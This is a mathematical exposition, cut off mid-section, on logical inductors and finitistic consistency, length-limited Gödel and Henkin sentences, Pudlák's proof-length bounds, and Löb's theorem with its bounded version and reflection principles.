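Let Con(Γ)(k) be the claim that no proof of ⊥ from Γ has k or fewer symbols. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every computable function f,

P_n(Con(Γ)(f(n))) → 1.

*Logical Induction* calls this theorem "belief in finitistic consistency". All these statements are true because Γ is consistent. A finite search can verify each one, so Γ proves it, and the theorem follows by provability induction.

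The function f can grow as fast as any computable function. For example, f(n) could be the Ackermann function Ack(n, n), which eventually exceeds 2^n, 2^(2^n) and every other tower of exponentials of a fixed height. For large n, the price of "no contradiction in PA has Ack(n, n) or fewer symbols" is close to 1 by day n, although nobody could carry out the search even for n = 10. Similarly, if a program always halts and tries a new way of deriving a contradiction from PA on each input, the price of "the program succeeds on input n" tends to 0, however long the attempts take.

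The theorem assumes that Γ is consistent. It does not give someone who doubts the consistency of PA an independent reason for confidence, because they should also doubt that an inductor over PA arrives at these prices.

The argument also works for other theories. If Γ′ is any consistent theory whose axioms a machine can recognise, then "no contradiction in Γ′ has f(n) or fewer symbols" is true and a finite search settles it, so its price tends to 1. Γ′ may be much stronger than Γ. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which prove that PA is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, PA cannot prove that it is, because ZFC proves everything PA proves and would then prove its own consistency. An inductor over PA still learns to price ZFC's finite consistency statements near 1.

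A stranger example is the theory PA*, which adds the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA. PA* is consistent, but an inductor over it assigns "PA* is inconsistent" a price that tends to 1. By belief in finitistic consistency, the day-n price of "no contradiction in PA* has f(n) or fewer symbols" also tends to 1, for every computable f. The inductor therefore approaches certainty that a contradiction exists and that it has more than f(n) symbols, however fast f grows.

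### Telling inconsistent theories apart

A much simpler rule also achieves these results. It prices every consistency claim at 1 until a search finds a contradiction, then changes the price to 0. The rule is never wrong about a consistent theory, and it eventually corrects its price for any inconsistent theory because the search eventually finds a contradiction. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider the two theorems unimpressive on their own.

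The simple rule does badly on a sequence of inconsistent theories whose contradictions are hard to find. Let Γ′_n be PA plus the axiom "prg(n) = 3". PA refutes this axiom, so every Γ′_n is inconsistent. The obvious way to find the contradiction is to run prg on input n, which may take far longer than the time available by day n. If there is no quicker way, the rule assigns probability 1 to "Γ′_n is consistent" on day n. It eventually corrects each probability, but by then it is making the same mistake about later theories.

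A logical inductor avoids this. For any efficiently computable sequence of inconsistent theories, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

P_n("Γ′_n is inconsistent") → 1 and P_n("Γ′_n is consistent") → 0.

A true claim of inconsistency is a theorem of Γ because it can be proved by writing out the contradiction and checking it. Provability induction applies regardless of the contradiction's length.

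The opposite rule, which prices every theory as inconsistent, would also satisfy this theorem but be wrong about every consistent theory. The inductor's prices have to be right for both sequences of consistent theories and sequences of inconsistent ones. The inductor can also price two claims about the same theory differently. If the shortest contradiction in Γ′_n always has more than f(n) symbols, the price of "Γ′_n is consistent" tends to 0 while the price of "no contradiction in Γ′_n has f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to 1.

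### Programs that halt and programs that run forever

One might object that belief in finitistic consistency is about computations that search for contradictions, not about the axioms of PA. Garrabrant and colleagues accept this objection and then treat computations in general.

Given an efficiently computable list of programs that all halt, the market's day-n price for "the nth program halts" tends to 1. A rule that priced every program as halting would do as well, so programs that run forever are the more interesting case. If Γ proves, for each program on an efficiently computable list, that it never halts, then provability induction directly implies that the day-n price of "the nth program halts" tends to 0.

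Some programs run forever although Γ cannot prove it. An example is the program that searches for a contradiction in Γ. Γ proves that this program halts if and only if Γ is inconsistent, so the limiting price of "it halts" is c. By non-dogmatism, every program of this kind keeps a positive limiting price for halting. But a time limit has the same effect as a limit on proof length. For any efficiently computable list of programs that never halt, and any computable f,

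P_n("the nth program halts within f(n) steps") → 0,

because running the program for f(n) steps shows the claim to be false. Garrabrant and colleagues put such programs in a "don't hold your breath" category. It also contains programs that do halt, but only after an enormous number of steps.

These theorems are consistent with Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts, because each theorem assumes that all the programs on the list behave alike. Suppose the list contained every program, and the day-n price of "the nth program halts" converged to the truth. From some day N onwards, the price would be above 1/2 for every program that halts and below 1/2 for every program that does not. One could then decide halting by comparing the price with 1/2, using a finite table of answers for the programs before the Nth. Turing's result rules this out, so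 on the full list the prices must fail to be on the right side of 1/2 infinitely often, as must prices set by any other computable method.

### A theorem with no short proof

The Gödel sentence G has a length-limited version. For each n, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence δ_n such that

Γ ⊢ δ_n ↔ "δ_n has no proof of at most 2^n symbols".

Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, uses sentences of this kind, with the informal reading "I do not have a T-proof of length ≤ n", where T is the theory. Unlike G, δ_n is a theorem:

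1. Suppose δ_n has a proof of at most 2^n symbols. Then Γ proves δ_n. By checking that proof, Γ also proves that δ_n has a proof of at most 2^n symbols, which is equivalent to ¬δ_n. This is impossible, because Γ is consistent.
2. So δ_n has no proof of at most 2^n symbols, and is therefore true.
3. A finite search confirms that there is no such proof. Γ can carry out this search, so it proves δ_n.
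4. By step 2, every proof of δ_n has more than 2^n symbols.

The corresponding argument for G stops after step 2, because no finite search covers proofs of every length.

For n = 20 the limit is 1,048,576, so every proof of δ_20 has more than 1,048,576 symbols. In the standard deductive process, which reveals proofs of at most n symbols by day n, δ_20 does not appear until after day 1,048,576. The sentence itself is short, and a computer can write δ_n quickly for any n. By provability induction, P_n(δ_n) → 1. Once the market has learned the pattern, it prices δ_n near 1 by day n, although the proof will not appear for another 2^n − n days at least. (The theorem does not say whether 20 days are enough to learn the pattern.)

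The same argument works with any computable function f in place of 2^n. For each such f, there is a sequence of theorems in which every proof of the nth theorem has more than f(n) symbols, but the theorem's price on day n tends to 1 as n grows.

The price of "δ_n has a proof" also tends to 1, and the price of "δ_n has a proof of at most 2^n symbols" tends to 0. The doubt of size c about G and □G therefore does not arise here.

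### How long the proofs have to be

Γ can prove Con(Γ)(k) by checking all strings of at most k symbols, but such a proof has length exponential in k. In 1979 the logician Harvey Friedman asked whether there are proofs of length polynomial in k. According to Pudlák, Friedman had shown that any proof of Con(Γ)(k) in Γ has length at least k^ε for some constant ε > 0.

The lower bound comes from the length-limited Gödel sentence. Let δ(m) be the version with limit m. Within Γ, if δ(m) is false, it has a proof of at most m symbols. A second proof, of length polynomial in m, verifies the first and derives ¬δ(m). Together the two proofs give a contradiction of at most p(m) symbols, for some polynomial p. Γ therefore has a short proof of "if Con(Γ)(p(m)), then δ(m)". Adding a few lines to a proof of Con(Γ)(p(m)) would then give a proof of δ(m). Any proof of δ(m) must have more than m symbols, so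 a proof of Con(Γ)(p(m)) needs nearly m symbols. If p(m) were m³, for instance, a proof of Con(Γ)(k) would need roughly the cube root of k symbols.

In the 1980s, Pudlák answered Friedman's question by showing that polynomial length is enough for many theories, including PA and ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice). The method uses partial definitions of truth. No arithmetic formula defines truth for all arithmetic sentences, but for each level of complexity there is a formula that defines truth for sentences up to that level. A proof of at most k symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity, so PA can use a suitable partial definition to show that the axioms in the proof are true, that the rules of inference preserve truth, and that 0 = 1 is not true. The length of this argument is polynomial in k. For some finitely axiomatised theories and a suitable proof system, Pudlák narrowed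 the bounds to between k/(log k)² and k, up to constant factors.

These bounds show how much time an inductor over PA saves by predicting instead of waiting for a proof. A proof of Con(PA)(n) appears within a number of days polynomial in n, so prediction saves comparatively little time. The wait for a proof of Con(PA)(2^n) is exponential in n, but for large n the inductor assigns the sentence a probability close to 1 by day n.

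Much less is known about a theory's proofs of the finite consistency of a stronger theory. Pudlák conjectures that if T proves that S is consistent, no polynomial in k bounds the length of the shortest proofs of Con(T)(k) in S. For example, S could be PA and T could be PA + Con(PA). If the conjecture holds in this case, PA also has no polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of ZFC, because ZFC proves everything that PA + Con(PA) proves.

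*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) considers what a conjecture of this type would mean for a sceptic who accepts only a weak theory S and cares only about contradictions in PA of feasible length. If the conjecture were true, any proof in S that she could read would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself, so she might reasonably keep looking for longer ones.

Adding a true but unprovable axiom does not always have this effect. Pudlák reports a theorem of Pavel Hrubeš that, for suitable theories S, there is a true sentence that S cannot prove, but S has polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of S plus that sentence. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) studies a more natural example, a weakened consistency statement called slow consistency. PA cannot prove its own slow consistency, but it has polynomial-length proofs of the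 finite consistency of PA plus this statement.

Work in 2025 and 2026 has not settled the conjectures. *Adversarial Problems and the Limits of Uniform Resolution* (2025) recounts a partial result that Pudlák published in 2020. Even if an efficient procedure exists for writing proofs in T of the finite consistency of T + Con(T), the theory T + Con(T) cannot prove that the procedure always works.

Monroe (2026), in *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories*, still treats Pudlák's conjecture as unproved and a weaker one as open. The weaker conjecture is that for every sound theory S in a certain broad class, there is a true axiom φ such that S lacks polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of S + φ. A proof would imply NP ≠ coNP, and therefore P ≠ NP, which helps explain why none has been found. Monroe also shows that if such a φ exists for S, then for all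 sufficiently large k, S lacks polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of a weak base theory plus the exact kth value of the busy beaver function. That value is the longest time that a halting machine with k states can run.

Belief in finitistic consistency does not depend on any of these conjectures. If ZFC is consistent, an inductor over PA learns to assign Con(ZFC)(f(n)) a probability near 1 by day n, even if PA's proofs of these statements are not polynomial in length. The conjectures affect only how long the proofs take to appear.

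### Every instance, but not the general claim

For each fixed k, Con(Γ)(k) is a theorem, so its limiting probability is 1. Con(Γ), which covers every k, has limiting probability 1 − c. So if Γ is Σ1-sound, the inductor gives probability c to the existence of a contradiction, but probability 0 to a contradiction of at most k symbols, however large k is. This seems inconsistent, since a contradiction must have some finite length and the probabilities of all the possible lengths should add up to c.

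The missing probability, c, is the total probability of the worlds consistent with Γ in which Con(Γ)(k) is true for each ordinary k but Con(Γ) is false. The proof of a contradiction in such a world has a non-standard length, so the sum over ordinary lengths omits these worlds. The distribution therefore still obeys the laws of probability.

The same gap appears in the daily prices. For any computable f, affine provability induction implies that the day-n price of "Γ is inconsistent, but its shortest contradiction has more than f(n) symbols" tends to c. In the limit, the doubt about Γ's consistency therefore concerns only contradictions longer than f(n) symbols, however fast f grows.

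Artemov's *Provability of Consistency* (2026) describes a mechanical method that takes any number d and produces a PA-proof that d does not code a proof of 0 = 1. The method works out how complex the formulas coded by d are, chooses a partial definition of truth that covers them, and argues as in Pudlák's upper bound. PA also proves that this method works for every d, although it does not prove Con(PA). Artemov concludes that PA proves its own consistency in the sense David Hilbert intended, which concerned only real, finite proofs. On this view, Con(PA) is stronger because it also excludes non-standard "proofs".

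Artemov accepts Gödel's theorem but disputes the usual conclusion from it. One difficulty for this position is that a trivial method also passes the formal test. Given d, the method checks whether d codes a proof of 0 = 1. If d does not, the method writes out the check. If d does, the method derives from the contradiction that d does not, since anything follows from a contradiction. PA proves that this method always succeeds, but the method is no evidence of consistency. Artemov acknowledges the example and replies that informal judgment must exclude such methods, just as it excludes Rosser's formula when people interpret Gödel's theorem.

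If Artemov is right, an inductor over PA does become certain of PA's consistency, and c measures its doubt about a stronger claim, Con(PA). The inductor's prices are the same on either view. But only Con(PA) is useful as a premise. Adding it to PA gives new theorems, while adding all the instances gives none, because PA already proves them.

PA cannot even prove that it has a proof of every instance of the finite consistency of ZFC. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) explains that such a proof would imply a relative consistency claim. Suppose PA proved "for every k, PA proves Con(ZFC)(k)". PA also proves that if ZFC had a contradiction of some length k, PA could verify it and so refute Con(ZFC)(k). PA would therefore prove "if PA is consistent, so is ZFC". Since ZFC proves that PA is consistent, it would then prove its own consistency, which is impossible if ZFC is consistent.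 PA does prove the corresponding statement about its own finite consistency, yet the inductor's day-n prices tend to 1 in both cases.

### Why instances cannot always be enough

A different reasoner might close the gap by becoming certain of every universal claim whose instances are all true. Sawin and Demski showed, in a result published by MIRI, that a computable reasoner that does this and is coherent in the limit will become nearly certain that some true Π2 sentences are false.

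The diagonal lemma gives a short argument for this. Let P_n now stand for the daily probabilities of any such reasoner. Choose a small number ε, such as 0.01, and let σ be a sentence that is provably equivalent to

"for every m there is an n greater than m with P_n(σ) < ε".

The sentence σ is true exactly when its own probability falls below ε on infinitely many days. Since the probabilities are computable, σ is Π2.

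Suppose that σ is false. Then from some day m onwards, its probability is at least ε. For this m, "P_n(σ) ≥ ε for every n greater than m" is a true Π1 sentence, so the reasoner becomes certain of it. But this sentence implies ¬σ, so by coherence the probability of σ must converge to 0, which contradicts its staying at or above ε.

Therefore σ is true. The reasoner assigns σ a probability below ε infinitely often, so the limiting probability is at most ε. With ε = 0.01, the reasoner is, in the limit, at least 99 per cent confident that a true sentence is false. A smaller ε makes the error worse and changes only one numeral in σ.

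According to Garrabrant and colleagues, Sawin and Demski's work also shows that a method of assigning probabilities that Marcus Hutter and colleagues proposed in 2013 has no computable approximation. A logical inductor avoids the contradiction because it need not become certain of the Π1 sentence in the argument. If Γ does not prove that sentence, the sentence's limiting price is below 1.

An inductor can still be certain of many universal claims. If a computer can list a set of true Π1 sentences, they can be axioms of Γ, and their limiting prices are then 1. Con(PA), the consistency of PA + Con(PA), and so on form such a set. But no computer can list all the true Π1 sentences and nothing else. With such a list, one could solve the halting problem by running any program while waiting for the claim that it never halts, which is a Π1 sentence, to appear. A consistent Γ proves no false Π1 sentence,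 because it would also prove the counterexample. Γ must therefore leave some true Π1 sentence unproved, and by non-dogmatism that sentence's limiting price is below 1.

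## Löb's theorem and the belief that whatever is provable is true

Con(Γ) expresses only a minimal trust in Γ, since it excludes a proof of one particular falsehood. People who rely on PA usually trust it further than this, and take whatever it proves to be true. No single sentence of arithmetic expresses that belief, because no arithmetic formula defines truth for all arithmetic sentences. One can only break it up into separate sentences, one for each φ:

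□φ → φ, or "if φ is provable, then φ".

These sentences are the reflection instances of Γ. If all of Γ's theorems are true, then so are all its reflection instances, because φ is true when it is a theorem and □φ is false when it is not. In 1955 Löb showed that a theory as strong as PA proves the reflection instance for φ only if it also proves φ.

### The theorem and its proof

Löb's theorem is the following:

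if Γ ⊢ □φ → φ, then Γ ⊢ φ.

The converse is trivial, because a theory that proves φ also proves "if □φ, then φ". So Γ proves the reflection instance for φ exactly when it proves φ. Levine points out that the hypothesis concerns what the theory proves about itself. Someone outside the theory may have good reason to believe a reflection instance even though φ is not a theorem.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates the result with the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open at the time. A mathematician with no opinion about the hypothesis might still make the seemingly safe claim that if PA proves it, then it is true. But if PA could prove this claim, PA would also prove the Riemann hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false.

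The proof uses a sentence L that the diagonal lemma supplies for the property "if x is provable, then φ":

Γ ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ).

The philosopher Graham Priest, writing in Inference (2021), sets out the argument in essentially the following form. Assume that Γ ⊢ □φ → φ.

1. Γ ⊢ L → (□L → φ). This is one half of the equivalence.
2. Γ ⊢ □L → □(□L → φ), from line 1 by D1 and D2.
3. Γ ⊢ □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 2 by D2 again.
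4. Γ ⊢ □L → □□L, by D3.
5. Γ ⊢ □L → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
6. Γ ⊢ □L → φ, from line 5 and the assumption.
7. Γ ⊢ L, from line 6 by the other half of the equivalence.
8. Γ ⊢ □L, from line 7 by D1.
9. Γ ⊢ φ, from lines 6 and 8.

The first five lines hold for every φ and show that if L is provable, so is φ. Only line 6 uses the assumption, to infer φ from "φ is provable".

Replacing "provable" with "true" in the definition of L turns the same reasoning into a paradox, which Haskell Curry published in 1942. Let C be a sentence equivalent to "if C is true, then φ". On the ordinary understanding of truth, a sentence is true exactly when things are as it describes, so "if C is true, then C" needs no special assumption. The argument then establishes any φ at all, including Priest's example, "Julius Caesar was a frog". Löb's argument avoids the paradox because it has to assume the reflection instance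 for φ, which Γ does not prove when φ is false.

The usual response to Curry's paradox is to deny that the ordinary principle about truth holds for every sentence. In Inference, Priest objects that nothing similar can be said about provability. The reflection instances are all true, arguably by the meaning of "prove", so a good axiom system for arithmetic ought to prove them. Priest is drawn to systems whose logic allows some contradictions without letting everything follow from them. Some of these systems prove every truth of arithmetic and every reflection instance, but they also prove both G and ¬G. Such systems are no help to a logical inductor, because a world assigns each sentence exactly one truth value, and no plausible world would remain once the deductive process had revealed both G and ¬G.

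The proof uses only the diagonal lemma, ordinary logic, and D1, D2 and D3. Any other notion that satisfies these conditions therefore has the same limitation. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) applies the argument to knowledge. S5, the most common logic of knowledge, has counterparts of all three conditions and an axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. If the agent can also reason about self-referential sentences, then it knows every sentence, including the false ones.

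The standard logic of belief has no such axiom, but it assumes that agents never believe a contradiction. By the counterpart of D1, an agent believes this about itself, and by Löb's theorem it then believes a contradiction. Ahrenbach concludes that these logics need weaker axioms. An agent could instead affirm "if I know φ, then φ" only for the sentences it knows, just as PA affirms "if φ is provable, then φ" only for the sentences it proves. Ahrenbach leaves this option for future work, since it means giving up the principle that knowledge entails truth.

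### Gödel's second theorem and the Henkin sentence

When φ is ⊥, the reflection instance is □⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to ¬□⊥ and hence to Con(Γ). Löb's theorem then becomes "if Γ proves Con(Γ), then Γ proves a contradiction", which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Löb's theorem also follows from applying Gödel's second incompleteness theorem to the theory Γ + ¬φ. This theory is inconsistent exactly when Γ proves φ, and Γ can prove this equivalence. Suppose that Γ ⊢ □φ → φ. Given ¬φ, this reflection instance is equivalent to ¬□φ, which in turn is equivalent to the consistency of Γ + ¬φ. So Γ + ¬φ proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is therefore inconsistent, which means that Γ proves φ.

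Löb proved his theorem in answer to a question from the logician Leon Henkin. The Gödel sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability. Henkin asked about a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability:

Γ ⊢ H ↔ □H.

If Γ proves that a sentence H is equivalent to its own provability, then H is a theorem of Γ. Half of the equivalence is Γ ⊢ □H → H, so Γ ⊢ H by Löb's theorem. Without Löb's theorem, the equivalence does not seem to decide whether H is true, since H could apparently be either provable and true or unprovable and false.

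Applying the diagonal lemma to the property "x is provable and n = n" for each n gives a sequence of sentences H_1, H_2, H_3, …, each provably equivalent to the claim that it is provable. These sentences are quick to write down, so by provability induction P_n(H_n) → 1, and likewise P_n(□H_n) → 1. The nine lines above serve as a template for proving every H_n, and the length of the proof is polynomial in the number of digits of n. For large n, a deductive process that reveals proofs of at most n symbols by day n has therefore already revealed H_n, so a rule that simply waited for proofs would do just as well.

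### The price of a reflection instance

By non-dogmatism, a sentence has limiting price 1 exactly when it is a theorem. By Löb's theorem, a reflection instance is a theorem exactly when φ is. Therefore

P_∞(□φ → φ) = 1 if and only if Γ ⊢ φ.

In the limit, an inductor is certain that φ is true if provable only if Γ proves φ. This holds for every consistent Γ that contains PA, whether or not it is Σ1-sound.

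The price can still be high. A reflection instance is false only if φ is provable and false, so its limiting price falls short of 1 by P_∞(□φ and ¬φ). If φ is refutable, then ¬φ is a theorem and this shortfall is the price of □φ, which is the inconsistency price c. So

P_∞(□φ → φ) = 1 − c for every refutable φ.

If c = 0.1, for example, the inductor gives probability 0.9 to "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". For any efficiently computable sequence of refutable sentences φₙ, the day-n price of "if PA proves φₙ, then φₙ" also tends to 1 − c.

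For an independent φ, the theory Γ + ¬φ is useful again. Conditioning an inductor over Γ on ¬φ gives an inductor over Γ + ¬φ. Let c_φ be the inconsistency price of this second inductor. Since "Γ + ¬φ is inconsistent" is provably equivalent to □φ,

P_∞(□φ → φ) = 1 − (1 − P_∞(φ))·c_φ.

The Gödel sentence G has limiting price 1 − c. The theory Γ + ¬G proves its own inconsistency, so c_φ is 1 and the reflection instance for G also has price 1 − c. For the sentence "Γ is inconsistent", the second theory is Γ + Con(Γ). If the inconsistency of Γ and the inconsistency of Γ + Con(Γ) each had price 0.1, the reflection instance for this sentence would have price 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.91.

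The prices can also be very low if Γ is not Σ1-sound. For an inductor over PA*, where c = 1, the price of "if PA* proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" converges to 0.

If we add all the reflection instances of PA as axioms, the same doubt arises about the larger theory, just as it does when we add Con(PA), because proofs in the larger theory may use the new axioms.

### Reflection for proofs below a given length

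The restriction disappears if the reflection instance mentions only proofs up to a stated length. For any φ and any k, Γ proves

□_k φ → φ, or "if φ has a proof of at most k symbols, then φ".

There are two cases: either Γ proves φ, or a finite search confirms in Γ that φ has no proof that short. It does not matter whether φ is a theorem, refutable or independent. Provability induction then gives, for any efficiently computable sequence of sentences φ_n and any computable function f,

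P_n("if φ_n has a proof of at most f(n) symbols, then φ_n") → 1.

The sequence can mix theorems with falsehoods so that no efficient program can tell them apart. An inductor may then never learn which φ_n have short proofs, but it does learn that those with short proofs are true.

This affects the prices of the φ_n. In every world consistent with Γ, φ_n is true if it has a proof of at most f(n) symbols. By affine provability induction, the price of φ_n can therefore fall below the price of "φ_n has a proof of at most f(n) symbols" only by an amount that tends to zero. If an inductor keeps assigning probability 0.8 to the claim that φ_n has a proof of at most 2^n symbols, perhaps because about four-fifths of similar sentences turned out to have one, then for large n it must give φ_n a probability of nearly 0.8 or more. No such rule holds for proofs of unlimited length, and refutable sentences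 are counterexamples.

Löb's theorem might seem to forbid this. If Γ proves □_k φ → φ for k = 1, k = 2 and so on without end, it seems to have proved □φ → φ, since any proof has some length. But Γ has proved each of these sentences separately, and no single theorem gathers them together. The sentence that would do so is

"for every k, if φ has a proof of at most k symbols, then φ".

Since φ does not mention k, this is equivalent to "if φ has a proof of some length, then φ", which is □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, Γ proves it only if Γ proves φ.

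The slow program prg, an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, follows the same pattern, since Γ proves that the output is 0, 1 or 2 for each individual input, but not for all inputs at once. In the case of reflection, Γ comes even closer to the general statement, because it can carry out the two-case argument for an arbitrary k and so proves "for every k, Γ proves □_k φ → φ". Getting from this to "for every k, □_k φ → φ" would require the principle that whatever Γ proves is true.

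The proofs of the separate instances also grow with k. When φ is ⊥, the instance is equivalent to Con(Γ)(k), so Friedman's and Pudlák's bounds on proof length apply to it.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that a proof that a search fails may have to be longer than anything the search covered. For example, a program might search for a proof of at most k symbols that its own output is D, then output C if it finds one and D otherwise. If the theory is sound, no such proof exists, because the program would find it and output C. The search therefore fails and the program outputs D. Any proof in the theory that the output is D must be longer than k symbols, because the search would have found one of at most k symbols.

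A reasoner that acts only on proofs of at most k symbols may therefore be unable to prove, within k symbols, that a search of proofs up to that length will fail. Duclaux and colleagues treat it as an open question whether their own formal system can prove "no contradiction has k or fewer symbols" in about k symbols. A logical inductor's prices on length-limited reflection approach 1 however long the proofs are, so they do not depend on the answer.

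### The bounded Löb theorem

With a single sentence φ, gathering all the length limits together brings back the unlimited claim. Suppose instead that the sentence varies along with the limit. Let p(k) be a formula about the number k, and consider the sentence

"for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k)".

Critch showed that, under suitable conditions on f, if Γ proves the sentence above, then there is a number k̂ such that Γ proves "for every k greater than k̂, p(k)". Giving each number k a definite limit therefore does not allow Γ to prove the sentence when the p(k) are not theorems.

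The conditions involve a function 𝓔, which measures the cost of verifying a proof inside Γ. If φ has a proof of at most m symbols, then the claim □_m φ has a proof of at most 𝓔(m) symbols, and Γ itself proves that this is so. This is D3 with lengths attached. Critch's condition on proof length is

f(k) ≻ 𝓔(O(lg k)),

which means that f(k) must grow faster than any constant multiple of 𝓔(C·log k), for every constant C. If 𝓔(m) is proportional to m, as Critch expects for proof systems designed to be easy to check, f only has to grow faster than log k. Both f(k) = k and f(k) = √k would do.

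The logarithm appears because any proof of p(k) must contain the numeral for k, which takes about log k symbols in binary. If f(k) were smaller than the length of this numeral, no p(k) would have a proof within the limit. Γ could prove this for all k at once, and would then prove the general reflection sentence even for false p(k), so some condition of this kind is necessary.

Critch's proof follows Löb's, with a length limit on every box. Choose a function g that grows faster than log k but slowly enough that 𝓔(g(k)) stays well below f(k). A version of the diagonal lemma for formulas supplies ψ(k) such that Γ proves, for every k,

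ψ(k) ↔ (□_{g(k)} ψ(k) → p(k)).

1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. Verifying this proof takes at most 𝓔(g(k)) more. Combining the two gives a proof of p(k) that, for large k, has fewer than f(k) symbols.
2. By the hypothesis of the theorem, p(k) follows. Γ has now proved "if □_{g(k)} ψ(k), then p(k)" for all large k, and this is equivalent to ψ(k).
3. Step 2 gives one proof, of fixed length, that covers all large k. Specialising it to a particular k adds only about log k symbols. For large enough k, then, ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, and Γ can establish this in general.
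4. From steps 2 and 3, Γ proves p(k) for every k beyond some k̂.

Levine recounts that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, found a gap in the theorem's published proof while checking a list of open problems, and that Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July 2026. According to Levine, the theorem requires "internal domination", which means that Γ itself must prove that f(k) eventually exceeds the other lengths in the argument, and it is not enough for this to be true.

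A simple example shows why. Let p(k) be "no number up to k codes a proof of ⊥", and let f(k) be k if p(k) holds and 0 otherwise. Since Γ is consistent, f(k) is in fact always k, which grows quickly enough. Γ also proves the general reflection sentence for this p and f, because if p(k) were false, the limit f(k) would be 0, and no proof has 0 symbols. Without the correction, the theorem would imply that Γ proves p(k) for all large k, and hence that Γ proves its own consistency. Γ cannot prove that this f grows, so the corrected theorem does not apply to it.

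Duclaux and colleagues proved a version with f(k) = k for a specific system, PA with two extra constants, and checked it in the proof assistant Lean. Their version also bounds the length of the resulting proofs by showing that p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols for every sufficiently large k. They proved a polynomial bound of degree 16 on 𝓔 instead of assuming that 𝓔 is linear, and the proof of this bound takes up about 96,000 of the development's 159,000 lines. A polynomial bound is enough because the argument verifies only proofs whose length is polynomial in log k. However, (log₂ k)^16 does not drop below k until k passes 10^32, so a threshold calculated from this bound would be enormous.

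No one knows how long the proofs need to be. For the original theorem, Levine asks how many symbols the shortest proof of φ needs, given a proof of □φ → φ with k symbols. A polynomial bound with explicit constants, even for one standard system, would be progress.

The bounded theorem also settles whether a length-limited Henkin sentence is true. Let H(k) be equivalent to "H(k) has a proof of at most k symbols". When k is small, H(k) is false, because any proof must contain H(k), which alone has more than k symbols. When k is large, H(k) is true and has a proof within its own limit. Each sentence δ_n, which is equivalent to the claim that δ_n has no short proof, is also true, but every proof of δ_n is longer than the limit mentioned in δ_n.

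The bounded theorem limits prices in the same way as Löb's original theorem. If f meets the corrected condition, then by non-dogmatism and the bounded theorem, the general sentence "for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k)" has limiting price 1 only if Γ proves p(k) for all k beyond some point. An inductor's prices on the separate instances can therefore all approach 1 while its limiting price for the general sentence is below 1.

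### Is finitary trust enough?

In their 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues treat □φ → φ as the natural way for a deductive system to express trust in itself, and note that Gödel's second theorem rules it out when φ is ⊥. They add that logical inductors trust their deductive process "in a slightly weaker, finitary sense", meaning that the inductors believe in finitistic consistency. Length-limited reflection, the principle that whatever has a short enough proof is true, is more general. Finitistic consistency is the special case in which every φ_n is ⊥.

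There is a good case that this is all the trust anyone needs. Every proof that a person or machine will ever produce has a definite length, and a reader deciding whether to accept it needs only the reflection instance for that length. The remaining doubt about refutable sentences concerns only "proofs" longer than any computable limit, and a mathematician seems to lose nothing by keeping an open mind about those.

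The case against is that some decisions depend on a general rule. Someone who plans to rely on Γ indefinitely needs all the instances to hold together. When every φ_n is ⊥ and f is a function such as 2^n, the claim that they all hold amounts to Con(Γ), and an inductor over Γ never becomes certain of Con(Γ). A reasoner that must approve another reasoner's future conclusions in advance faces a similar problem. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* recounts an argument by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff that a purely logical agent can prove another agent trustworthy only if the other's reasoning system is strictly weaker. The separate instances do not help with such a proof, because Γ already proves each of them.

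This objection is correct, but it applies to every consistent theory to which Löb's theorem applies, not just to prices. A theorem prover over Γ also lacks the general rule, and it may have to wait a very long time for each instance. The inductor at least reasons in accordance with the rule before the proofs arrive. It cannot become certain of the rule itself, which matters if the task requires guaranteeing all the proofs in advance, but not if it only requires judging each proof as it arrives.

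Garrabrant and colleagues consider another objection to finitary trust, that the real difficulty was always self-reference and not the prediction of long computations. Length-limited reflection partly answers it. The two-case argument works for any φ_n, including G, L and the other products of the diagonal lemma, so the price of "if G has a proof of at most f(n) symbols, then G" also tends to 1. But the truth of these sentences depends on which proofs exist, not on the inductor's prices, so they are an easier test than a sentence whose truth depends on its own price.

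## Sentences about the market's own prices

Arithmetic can describe the market itself, so a price may affect whether a sentence is true.

### How arithmetic describes prices

A computer program produces the prices, so for each n and φ, Γ proves what the price P_n(φ) is. Γ therefore proves or refutes every comparison such as "the price of φ on day n is above 0.7".

Such a comparison is easy to write down because it contains the text of the market program, which is the same every day, together with φ and the numeral for n. Checking it means running the program. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm finds each day's prices by trying one candidate list after another, and it needs the prices of all earlier days before it can start. So the deductive process may not produce a theorem stating the day-n price of φ_n until long after day n, even though the market sets that price on day n.

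Let φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … be an efficiently computable sequence, and consider the claims "the price of φ_n on day n is above 0.7". Γ proves or disproves each one, but which ones are true depends on the market. Provability induction does not apply directly, because picking out the true claims, or replacing the false ones with "1 + 1 = 2", would require running the market.

Traders can avoid this problem because their orders may depend continuously on that day's prices. The market supplies the prices, so a trader can respond to the price of φ_n without computing it.

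### The introspection theorem

Let a_n and b_n be lower and upper bounds, which may themselves depend continuously on the prices, and let ψ_n be the claim

"a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n".

Choose efficiently computable positive margins δ_n that shrink to 0, such as 1/n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there are errors ε_n, also shrinking to 0, such that for every n:

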